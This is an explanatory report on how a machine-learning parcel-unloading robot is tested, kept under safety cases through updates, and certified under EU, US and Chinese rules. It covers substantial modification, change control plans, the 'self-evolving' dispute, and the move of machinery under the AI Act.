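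Retraining a grasping policy isn't a substantial modification if the manufacturer planned the update. If the warehouse retrains the policy on its own initiative, the change is unforeseen, and it may increase risk if the robot now drops more parcels. Even then, the modification is substantial only if the remedy is something like a second scanner connected to the safety controller, rather than padding on the floor.

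*New parcel types* don't meet even the first condition, because nobody has changed the machine, but they may still make the evidence worthless. If the new parcels are oily tins, the 3,000 stops with cardboard boxes and plastic bags show very little about whether the gripper will hold the tins.

Moving a conveyor changes the machine if the arm and belt are controlled to work as a single unit. Suppose the manufacturer didn't foresee the move, and it creates a gap where the arm could crush someone against the belt. If the warehouse guards the gap with a light curtain and has to modify the safety controls to connect it, the modification is substantial. It isn't substantial if a simple fixed fence is enough, even though the hazard is the same.

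*Learning during use* fits the definition worst. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes from similar wording in the AI Act that anticipated adaptation is not a substantial modification, while learning that the provider neither foresaw nor tested may be one. But a manufacturer can foresee that a robot will learn without foreseeing *what* it will learn. If the general prediction were enough, no learned behaviour could count as a substantial modification, however dangerous. It makes more sense to treat learning as foreseen only within limits that the manufacturer has stated and tested. It is also unclear who carries out the modification, and when, if the robot changes a little after every parcel.

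These readings are provisional. The regulation mostly applies from 20 January 2027, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). The European Commission is writing a guide to it, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the four chapters available by November 2026 don't cover substantial modification, and that the editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. Even so, the regulation's definition of substantial modification is clearer than the old directive, which gave little guidance on it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

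A change can therefore invalidate earlier test results without legally counting as a substantial modification. A maker who retests only after substantial modifications will then keep relying on results that no longer apply.

### Freezing the policy or fencing off the learning

The simplest strategy is to *freeze the policy*. All test results then still describe the version in use, but the robot never improves and the site keeps changing. In the earlier example of boxes and bags, the success rate of an unchanged policy fell when bags made up more of the load.

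Another strategy is to *confine learning to parts outside the safety function* and use a conventional device as the guard. This is one of the three uses of AI in the technical report TR 5469, and it suits existing practice. Adler and Feth, from the research institute Fraunhofer IESE and the sensor maker SICK, explain that industrial automation commonly relies on dedicated protective devices that evaluate their data in a fixed way. Under AMLAS, a designer can also set less demanding requirements for a learned component if a component that doesn't learn provides redundancy. The drawback is lost work, because a conventional scanner causes needless stops.

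### Approving changes in advance

Medical device regulators use a third strategy and approve a range of changes in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how US manufacturers can submit a plan that describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to make a new submission for each change in the plan (Federal Register, 2024).

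*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such an update to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The developers retrained it and evaluated it on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original device. It also had to be *non-inferior* to the previous version, meaning worse by no more than a set margin.

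The parcel robot also needs to be tested against both its previous version and a fixed target. If each new version only has to be within half a percentage point of the last, ten updates could reduce a 99% success rate to 94% without any version failing the comparison. A fixed target prevents this decline.

A plan for the parcel robot might allow retraining on new packaging but not a higher speed, a heavier load or a different gripper. It would not cover a change that nobody had foreseen. Such plans are still fairly uncommon even in medicine. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

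European law has comparable exceptions. The AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined at the first one, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. The words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation leave a similar gap. A vague plan would be convenient for the manufacturer but would provide no evidence about the next version.

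### Testing every update

*Regression testing* repeats earlier tests to check that an update hasn't made anything worse. The last column of the safety case shows which tests to repeat. A new grasping policy requires new grip trials, but the scanner's rating stays valid unless the policy changes how the robot uses the scanner.

These tests are practical for a release every few months, but they take too long for a policy that changes every hour. Suppose versions 3.2 and 3.3 both succeed with 99% of parcels. To have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new version is at most half a percentage point worse, the maker needs to test about 4,900 parcels per version. At one parcel every 10 seconds, that takes nearly 14 hours for each version.

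AMLAS suggests a *shadow deployment*, in which the new system runs in the real environment while a stable one remains in use. The learned person detector in the earlier arrangement ran this way, only recording what it would have done. This works less well for a grasping policy, because the log shows where version 3.3 would have gripped a bag but not whether the bag would have slipped.

### Safety cases that follow the field data

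A *dynamic safety case* is one that the maker keeps up to date with data from the robots in use. In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose using the safety argument to decide what to monitor. For the claim about stopped arms, the obvious measurement is the number of drops. At the claimed limit, 100 hours of work with 25 stops an hour should produce 2.5 drops on average. If the warehouse records 8, the claim is probably false, because the chance of 8 or more drops at that limit is below 1%.

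The same approach is much weaker for rare events. As with trials, a year without an accident at one warehouse is almost no evidence of whether the stop meets Performance Level d. Field data are better for showing that an assumption has failed than for proving that a serious injury is sufficiently unlikely.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical examples of dynamic safety cases are scarce. It develops argument templates for robots that work beside people, and proposes using a *digital twin*, a simulation kept in step with the real robot, to reduce uncertainty. *Fraunhofer IFF demonstrates adaptive safety logic for industrial robots* (All About Industries) describes a case study in which a digital twin simulates each adaptation to a disruption before the robot carries it out. This check cannot reveal risks that the simulation leaves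 out.

Keeping such a safety case current also takes a lot of work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several obstacles: too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically, and a lack of common standards and tools. The parcel robot's maker could start by tracking a few indicators and have an engineer review the case whenever one crosses its limit.

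### ARC-2: compliance as a distance

In *ARC-2* (November 2026), Eide and Holt propose measuring continuously how far a robot has moved from the state in which somebody certified it. The certified baseline *B* is a region, because a robot can vary somewhat and still match its evidence. If *S* is the robot's current state, the distance from the baseline is

Δ = the smallest value of ‖*S* − *b*‖ over all states *b* in *B*

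The distance is zero inside the region and positive outside it. Eide and Holt track differences in the robot's model, its tested abilities, its work on site, and its environment. If one of the first three grows too large, the robot loses some of its permissions and may have to repeat its tests. If the environment has changed too much, the robot may be working exactly as before, so the remedy is to certify it for the new conditions or revise the conditions in its certificate.

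Suppose the baseline covers loads with up to 33% bags and up to 25 protective stops an hour. The robot now handles loads with 40% bags and makes 31 stops an hour. The extra bags are a change in the environment, and the extra stops are a change in the robot's work. To combine them into a single distance, somebody has to decide how many stops an hour are equivalent to one percentage point of bags. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they haven't fully specified such a measure, and that in practice Δ would be a set of separate indicators.

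Comparing version numbers is pointless for a policy that keeps learning. One proposal is to check whether the policy stays within limits approved in advance, as in the FDA's predetermined change control plans. It would also reduce a robot's permissions automatically but require a person to approve any increase. A robot that loses permission needn't stop immediately. A parcel robot, for example, could first put down the box it is holding.

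Eide and Holt tested none of this proposal on a robot or in simulation, and they give no validated thresholds or false-alarm rates. They leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs a Performance Level. They acknowledge these gaps and disclose their commercial interest, since their company, Wybe Labs, develops governance tools for autonomous systems.

Separating changes in the robot from changes in its surroundings is useful even without the rest of the framework. The distance is harder to defend because it doesn't measure risk. A policy that takes a completely different route to the belt may be just as safe, while one that grips a bag two centimetres closer to its edge may drop it.

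### Does a conventional safety layer make retraining harmless?

Much of this work would be unnecessary if a common argument were sound. The argument is that retraining can't make the robot less safe because it changes only the policy's commands, and a rated scanner, controller and pair of contactors stop the arm before anyone can reach it, whatever those commands are.

This is largely right for the claim about reaching the arm. Version 3.3 can keep version 3.2's separation distance of 2.32 metres without new trials, as long as rated functions enforce the limits on the arm's speed and stopping time.

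However, a new policy can break the assumptions behind the limits. For example, it may learn to lift two 20 kg parcels at once to save time. This is plausible because the policy in the Siemens factory grasped several bags in 23% of its failed runs. If the braking force stays the same and the arm's moving parts count as 30 kg, the second parcel reduces the braking rate from 5 to about 3.6 m/s². The earlier proof had no margin left at 4.2 m/s². A rated load check that blocks double picks would solve this problem.

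Changed behaviour can also raise the *demand* on the safety function, meaning how often it has to act. As noted earlier, more frequent stops wear out the contactors sooner. If protective stops rise from 25 an hour to 100, the figures change as follows:

| | 25 stops an hour | 100 stops an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to dangerous failure, per contactor | 100 years | 25 years |
| PFHD of the pair | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
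| PFHD of the whole chain | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace contactors after | 10 years | 2.5 years |

The chain stays within Performance Level d only if someone notices that the contactors now need replacing four times as often and replaces them. A robot that stops every 36 seconds also gives staff a strong reason to bypass the scanner.

Finally, the safety layer can't respond to hazards it doesn't sense, such as badly stacked parcels, and retraining can add new hazards of this kind. If the new policy works faster by pulling parcels from the bottom of the stack in the trailer, the arm will still stop for a worker who walks in, but the overhanging parcels may fall.

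Before releasing version 3.3, the maker can therefore keep the old distance calculation, but it should count protective stops, check for double picks and inspect what the robot leaves behind in the trailer. One eight-hour shift is enough to distinguish 25 stops an hour from 100, but a person has to inspect the trailer to find unstable walls of parcels.

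## Who certifies, and under which law

In the European Union, the maker of the parcel robot must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it, even with a complete safety case. For some learned safety components, an independent body must take part. In the United States, most of the legal duties fall on the warehouse that uses the robot.

### Standards, certificates, CE marks and permission

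A brochure that calls a robot "ISO certified and CE approved" mixes up several things:

| | Who issues it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A standards body such as ISO | Experts agreed on a method or requirement |
| Certificate | A test laboratory or other independent body | What the body examined met the requirements listed |
| CE mark | The manufacturer | The manufacturer declares that the machine meets the EU laws that call for the mark |
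| Permission to sell | Nobody, for ordinary machinery | A machine that complies may go on sale, and authorities can step in later |

No authority issues CE marks. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), member states may not block machines that comply, but their market surveillance authorities can check machines already on the market and act against any that don't.

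A certificate doesn't relieve the manufacturer of liability. In their presentation *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, the lawyers Launer and Karrasch (2026) explain that a manufacturer who affixes the CE mark takes responsibility for compliance with every EU law that requires the mark. An injured worker can also claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. New EU liability rules, which member states must introduce by 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and poor cybersecurity as a possible defect. Courts often use standards to judge whether a company was negligent.

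If the warehouse buys an arm, a base and a policy from three suppliers, builds the parcel robot itself and puts it to work, it is the manufacturer and has a manufacturer's duties, even though it never sells a robot.

### What the Machinery Regulation asks of a learning machine

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027 without a transition period. A robot that reaches the market on 19 January falls under the old directive, and an identical one that follows a day later falls under the new rules. These include essential health and safety requirements for autonomous and "self-evolving" machines, which Launer and Karrasch summarise. On the parcel robot, they might work like this:

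| Requirement | Parcel robot |
|---|---|
| The controls keep the machine within its defined range of movement | The arm stays between the trailer and the belt, whatever shortcut the policy has learned |
| Learning doesn't shift the limits of safety functions | The policy can't raise the arm's speed limit |
| The machine records data on safety-related decisions | After an accident, investigators can see what the detector reported |
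| The machine tells people what it is about to do and why | A display announces that the base will reverse to fetch a fallen box |
| An autonomous mobile machine has a supervisory function | Somebody can monitor the robot from a control room |
| Safety functions work without the operator | The scanner stops the arm even if nobody is watching |

A learned policy with conventional guards can meet the first two requirements, because a rated controller can enforce both limits. The fourth is harder to meet, because a VLA can display a sentence about its next movement, but that sentence may not describe what caused the movement.

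The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover software updates foreseen at the time of sale and hazards from behaviour the machine is intended to develop later.

The essential requirements set aims, and *harmonised standards* give the details. These are European standards that the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers, which is called a *presumption of conformity*. A manufacturer may use other solutions but must then show in the technical file that they work.

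Manufacturers have few standards to follow for AI yet. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), a review of about 670 existing standards was nearly complete in April 2026. The Commission planned to cite these standards again under the new regulation, restricting those that don't cover new requirements such as AI safety. A restricted standard might therefore support the parcel robot's fences and brakes but not its learned person detector.

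An international standard does not automatically give a presumption of conformity either. At the same meeting, France objected that the draft of the new ISO 12100 would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, while the Machinery Regulation requires physical guards. The participants agreed that the draft needed work.

### When an independent body must take part

The manufacturers of most machines carry out the conformity assessment themselves. An annex lists the exceptions in two parts. For products in Part A, the assessment must always involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation designated by a member state. For products in Part B, manufacturers can do without one if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

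The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour that rely on machine learning to perform a safety function, and machines with such systems built in. The European Union justifies including these two on the grounds that they are opaque, autonomous, connected and dependent on data, which might make harm more likely and more severe.

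The notified body examines only the machine's learning system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). If the parcel robot's maker buys a learned person detector that has already passed such an assessment, the robot doesn't need another assessment just because it contains the detector. But the maker still has to assess how the detector and the robot work together, because a detector that passed at a height of two metres may see much less from a low base between stacks of boxes.

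Manufacturers can choose between three procedures. In a type-examination, the notified body examines a representative design. In full quality assurance, it assesses the manufacturer's system for designing, making and testing the product. In unit verification, it examines an individual machine. Full quality assurance probably suits frequent updates best, because it covers the process that produces each version. Type-examination certificates last at most five years from the date of issue, so one issued in July 2026 will have lost half a year before the manufacturer can use it.

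The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B. The possible grounds for keeping a high-risk category in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertain methods of risk assessment. If good standards for learned detectors appear, manufacturers may one day be able to assess the detectors themselves, without a notified body.

### Does a frozen network evolve?

A network that keeps learning on site clearly falls under Part A if it performs a safety function. Lawyers and test companies disagree about whether Part A also covers a network that stopped learning before it left the factory.

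On the narrow reading, which Launer and Karrasch adopt, a fully trained system that no longer develops is not self-evolving. This fits the ordinary meaning of the term, since a network with fixed parameters changes only when somebody replaces it. It also fits the structure of the phrase. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate conditions. If every trained network were self-evolving, the second condition would add almost nothing to the first.

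On the broad reading of "self-evolving", training counts as the evolution, and its results appear when the machine runs. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* holds that a model with fixed parameters may qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek tests and certifies products, so it would gain business from this reading, but the Commission's policy officer for machinery has also supported it informally. In CEN's *Webinar 'Gap-analysis of harmonised standards for machinery against the new Machinery Regulation'* (2024), a participant suggested that only systems that keep learning in operation were affected. The officer replied that what matters is whether anyone can predict how the system will react, and that an unpredictable system should count as self-evolving if it concerns a safety function.

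The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, leave it unclear whether a frozen person detector belongs in Part A. They exempt software that is "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector seems to meet the first half but not the second, because it learned to recognise a crouching worker from data instead of being programmed to. The reasons for including learning systems in Part A also apply only partly. A frozen network is as opaque and dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning, but it is less autonomous in the sense that it can't change itself.

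Predictability is a poor substitute for the missing definition. A frozen network is predictable in the sense that it normally gives the same output for the same image, but nobody can predict how it will respond to untested images. Another participant in the webinar objected that if the law means "predictable", it should use that word and define it. The reply was that market surveillance authorities decide what the term means, and the EU Court of Justice makes the final decision if they disagree.

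The two readings lead to different results for the parcel robot:

| What stops the arm for people | Notified body on the narrow reading | Notified body on the broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner with fixed rules, whatever policy moves the arm | Not for AI | Not for AI |
| Frozen person detector | No | Yes |
| Detector that the maker retrains every quarter | Probably not | Yes |
| Detector that learns on site | Yes | Yes |

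The third row is uncertain because, according to another answer in the webinar, the words "or partially" are there so that a tiny manual adjustment doesn't exempt a system. If the detector retrains automatically on a fleet's data and an engineer only presses a button to release each version, an authority could reasonably call that partial self-evolution.

Although the narrow reading fits the wording better, the broad one fits the reasons behind it. The Commission's unfinished guide could favour either reading, but it won't be binding. Until a court rules, a maker who relies on a frozen detector for safety would be wise to involve a notified body. An unnecessary assessment wastes time and money, but skipping a required one could force the maker to take the robot off the market.

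### How machinery left the AI Act's direct rules

The dispute also affects which AI rules apply. Under the EU's AI Act, an AI safety component in a product such as a machine is *high-risk* only if the product must also undergo third-party assessment, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) describes. If a frozen detector doesn't need a notified body, the Act's high-risk requirements generally don't apply to it either.

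The AI Act lists product laws in two sections. Its high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A, but hardly any of them apply to products under Section B, for which equivalent requirements have to come through the product's own law. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The Commission must now add the relevant high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, amendments that it adopts itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. According to a note from the Northern Ireland Assembly, the acts have to cover areas including risk management, data governance, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use harmonised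 standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that high-risk systems that follow them meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for such systems.

No draft delegated act seems to have been published by early December 2026. An article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the effect of the change will depend on what these acts contain (*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026).

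The same regulation narrowed what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system now performs one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, not if it solely improves performance, convenience or efficiency. A policy that only picks parcels therefore seems not to perform a safety function. It is still arguably a *safety component*, because that term also covers parts whose failure endangers people, and the policy could drop a 20 kg parcel on a worker's foot. Even so, the policy isn't high-risk as long as a conventional scanner protects people, because nothing in the robot then requires third-party assessment for AI.

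### The unions' objection and the case for the change

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the move. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) makes the confederation's case with an imaginary forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no warning or record, so nobody can establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

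Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act contained clear obligations on matters such as data governance and quality management, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent. Nobody knows how fully the delegated acts will restore them. AI Act standards can fill the gap temporarily, but a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one. Ståhl and Romani add that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. Launer and Karrasch, writing before the change, confirm that one set of technical documents could serve both laws.

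Industry wanted simpler rules because, under the old arrangement, a person detector built into a machine could fall under two laws with overlapping demands. According to EUROGIP, the change should spare manufacturers a separate assessment under the AI Act, and the Northern Ireland Assembly's note reports that industry welcomed it for this reason. Trade associations had earlier asked to postpone the Machinery Regulation's rules for AI safety components too, but IBF Solutions reports that they had dropped that request by March 2026 without giving reasons. ETUC had opposed any delay, arguing that companies that hadn't prepared by then wouldn't use the extra time either.

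The legislators reply that the requirements are being moved rather than dropped. The regulation obliges the Commission to ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and the deadline of 2 August 2028 is the day the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to products in Section A. This largely answers ETUC on timing, because machinery would have had no directly applicable high-risk rules before that date even if it had stayed in Section A. The lost time comes from the postponement for all Section A products, which were originally due to comply by 2 August 2027.

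ETUC has a stronger case about what happens if the Commission is late or the Parliament or Council blocks its act. The AI Act's rules would have started to apply automatically under Section A, but Section B has nothing to replace them. ETUC's argument about standards is also sound. A manufacturer who follows an AI Act standard on training data is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI, but until the delegated acts apply, one who ignores training data may not be violating any specific requirement about it.

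The forklift example is less convincing for record-keeping, because the Machinery Regulation already requires self-evolving control systems to record data on safety-related decisions. But if the brake uses a frozen network, the narrow reading might exempt it from that requirement too.

### The United States regulates the workplace

No federal agency approves industrial robots before they go on sale in the United States, and the country has no equivalent of the CE mark. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no standard specifically for robots, so it relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and on cutting off power during maintenance. Where those rules don't apply, it uses the *general duty clause*, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

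To enforce the general duty clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A published standard helps to prove both. The main one for robots is ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but after an accident OSHA can use it as evidence against a warehouse that ignored it.

This works well for known hazards but less well for new ones. Everybody recognises that an arm can crush a worker. If a retrained robot starts pulling parcels from the bottom of the stack, OSHA may find it harder to show that anyone recognised the danger, unless the warehouse's own reports mention falling boxes. Good records of near misses help prevent accidents, but OSHA can also use them against the employer.

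Laboratories certify robots mainly because of electrical safety rules. OSHA generally expects electrical equipment at work to carry the certification of a *nationally recognised testing laboratory*, a private organisation that OSHA has accredited for particular product standards. The usual standard is UL 1740 for an industrial arm and UL 3100 for a driverless base. UL 3300 covers robots for service, communication, information, education and entertainment, so it might suit a robot that guides shoppers, but not one that unloads trailers. A laboratory's mark on the parcel robot would cover the equipment tested but not the learned policy.

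If the robot injures a worker, workers' compensation usually pays and in most cases prevents the worker from suing the employer. The worker can still sue the manufacturer under state product liability law. The manufacturer therefore has a strong financial reason to follow R15.06, even though OSHA's requirements apply to its customer, the employer.

### China plans standards for what humanoids can do

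In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, and for more than 200 companies to promote and apply them. People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the standards would cover methods of testing and grading capabilities, as well as safety and ethics. For industry, the draft proposes requirements on what humanoids can do and how well they adapt to structured and semi-structured workplaces.

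EU machinery law leaves performance grading to buyers and sellers. A shared grading method could help a warehouse compare two humanoids, provided the test resembles the warehouse's own work. The draft covers only robots with a human-like form, so it would include a humanoid that unloads a trailer but not the parcel robot, an arm on a mobile base, that does the same job. The draft and the ministry's December proposals for mandatory standards are both plans for writing standards, and neither yet contains criteria that a tester could apply.

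### Who writes what

Several organisations write the documents that an assessor might use:

| Body | Field | Relevance to the parcel robot |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TC 299 | Robots | ISO 10218 for the arm, and drafts for mobile and balancing robots |
| ISO/TC 199 | Machinery safety in general | Risk assessment, Performance Levels and the position of safeguards |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Artificial intelligence | TR 5469 and, with IEC's functional safety experts, the TS 22440 series |
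| CEN and CENELEC | European standards | Standards that can give a presumption of conformity in the EU |
| A3 | American robot standards | R15.06 for the arm and R15.08 for mobile robots |
| ASTM | Test methods | Ways to measure driving, grasping and assembly |
| IEEE | Voluntary engineering standards | Its humanoid study group proposed work on performance measures |

A3, the Association for Advancing Automation, is the robot industry's North American trade association. About half of the roughly 800 harmonised standards under the old Machinery Directive are European adoptions of ISO or IEC standards, according to the European Commission's minutes. A robot maker that takes part in an ISO committee can therefore influence the rules in Europe and the United States at the same time.

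The split between standards is awkward for a machine that is both a robot and a vehicle. ISO's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots* describes a working draft, ISO 26058-1, for robots that travel on the ground in workplaces closed to the public. A second part, on applications, will come later. The draft excludes industrial trucks, which have their own standard, and self-balancing robots. The maker of the parcel robot must therefore decide whether the robot's base is a truck or a mobile robot. American makers are better off because R15.08 already covers mobile platforms that carry an arm.

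### The parcel robot goes through approval

Suppose the maker builds the complete robot, uses a frozen grasping policy and relies on a rated laser scanner to stop the arm. In the EU, approval would go roughly as follows:

1. The maker defines the intended use, which is unloading parcels of up to 20 kg at loading docks closed to the public. A VLA's ability to do other jobs doesn't extend this use.
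2. It assesses the risks, including those from planned updates and from the arm and base working together.
3. It checks whether machine learning performs any safety function. Here it doesn't, so no notified body is needed for AI.
4. It applies the available standards and documents its own solutions where they run out.
5. It compiles the technical file, signs the declaration of conformity and affixes the CE mark.

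If the maker replaces the scanner with a learned person detector, the third step changes. A detector that learns on site must be assessed by a notified body. Whether a frozen detector also needs this assessment depends on how "self-evolving" is interpreted.

In the United States, the same maker would follow R15.06 and R15.08 and have a recognised laboratory test the electrical equipment. The warehouse would then assess the installed robot, train its staff and be accountable to OSHA for the robot's safety. No official would check whether the person detector evolves, though in a lawsuit a jury might consider whether it was reasonable to rely on it.

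In both places, an assessor would soon reach questions that no published standard settles:

| Question | Nearest document | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Does a learned detector miss few enough people? | TS 22440, unfinished | An accepted way to get from test results to a Performance Level |
| Will a policy that learns on site stay within its limits? | The Machinery Regulation's requirements for self-evolving controls | The tests, and how many of them are enough |
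| Are the arm and base safe together? | R15.08 in the United States, ISO 26058 in draft | A finished international standard |
| Could the parcels left in the trailer fall on someone? | ISO 12100's general method | A test of how safely a policy leaves a stack |
| Does the robot place 99% of parcels on the belt? | ASTM and NIST test methods for related tasks | A shared definition of success, so the sales contract has to supply one |

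The law applies even while standards are missing. Ahmadi and Haas (2026), two lawyers writing about the new rules for AI in machinery, advise manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to take the state of science and technology into account to avoid liability. The maker of a person detector based on machine learning therefore has to propose what counts as enough evidence and defend that choice. Two competent notified bodies could reach different conclusions from the same 30,000 test images.
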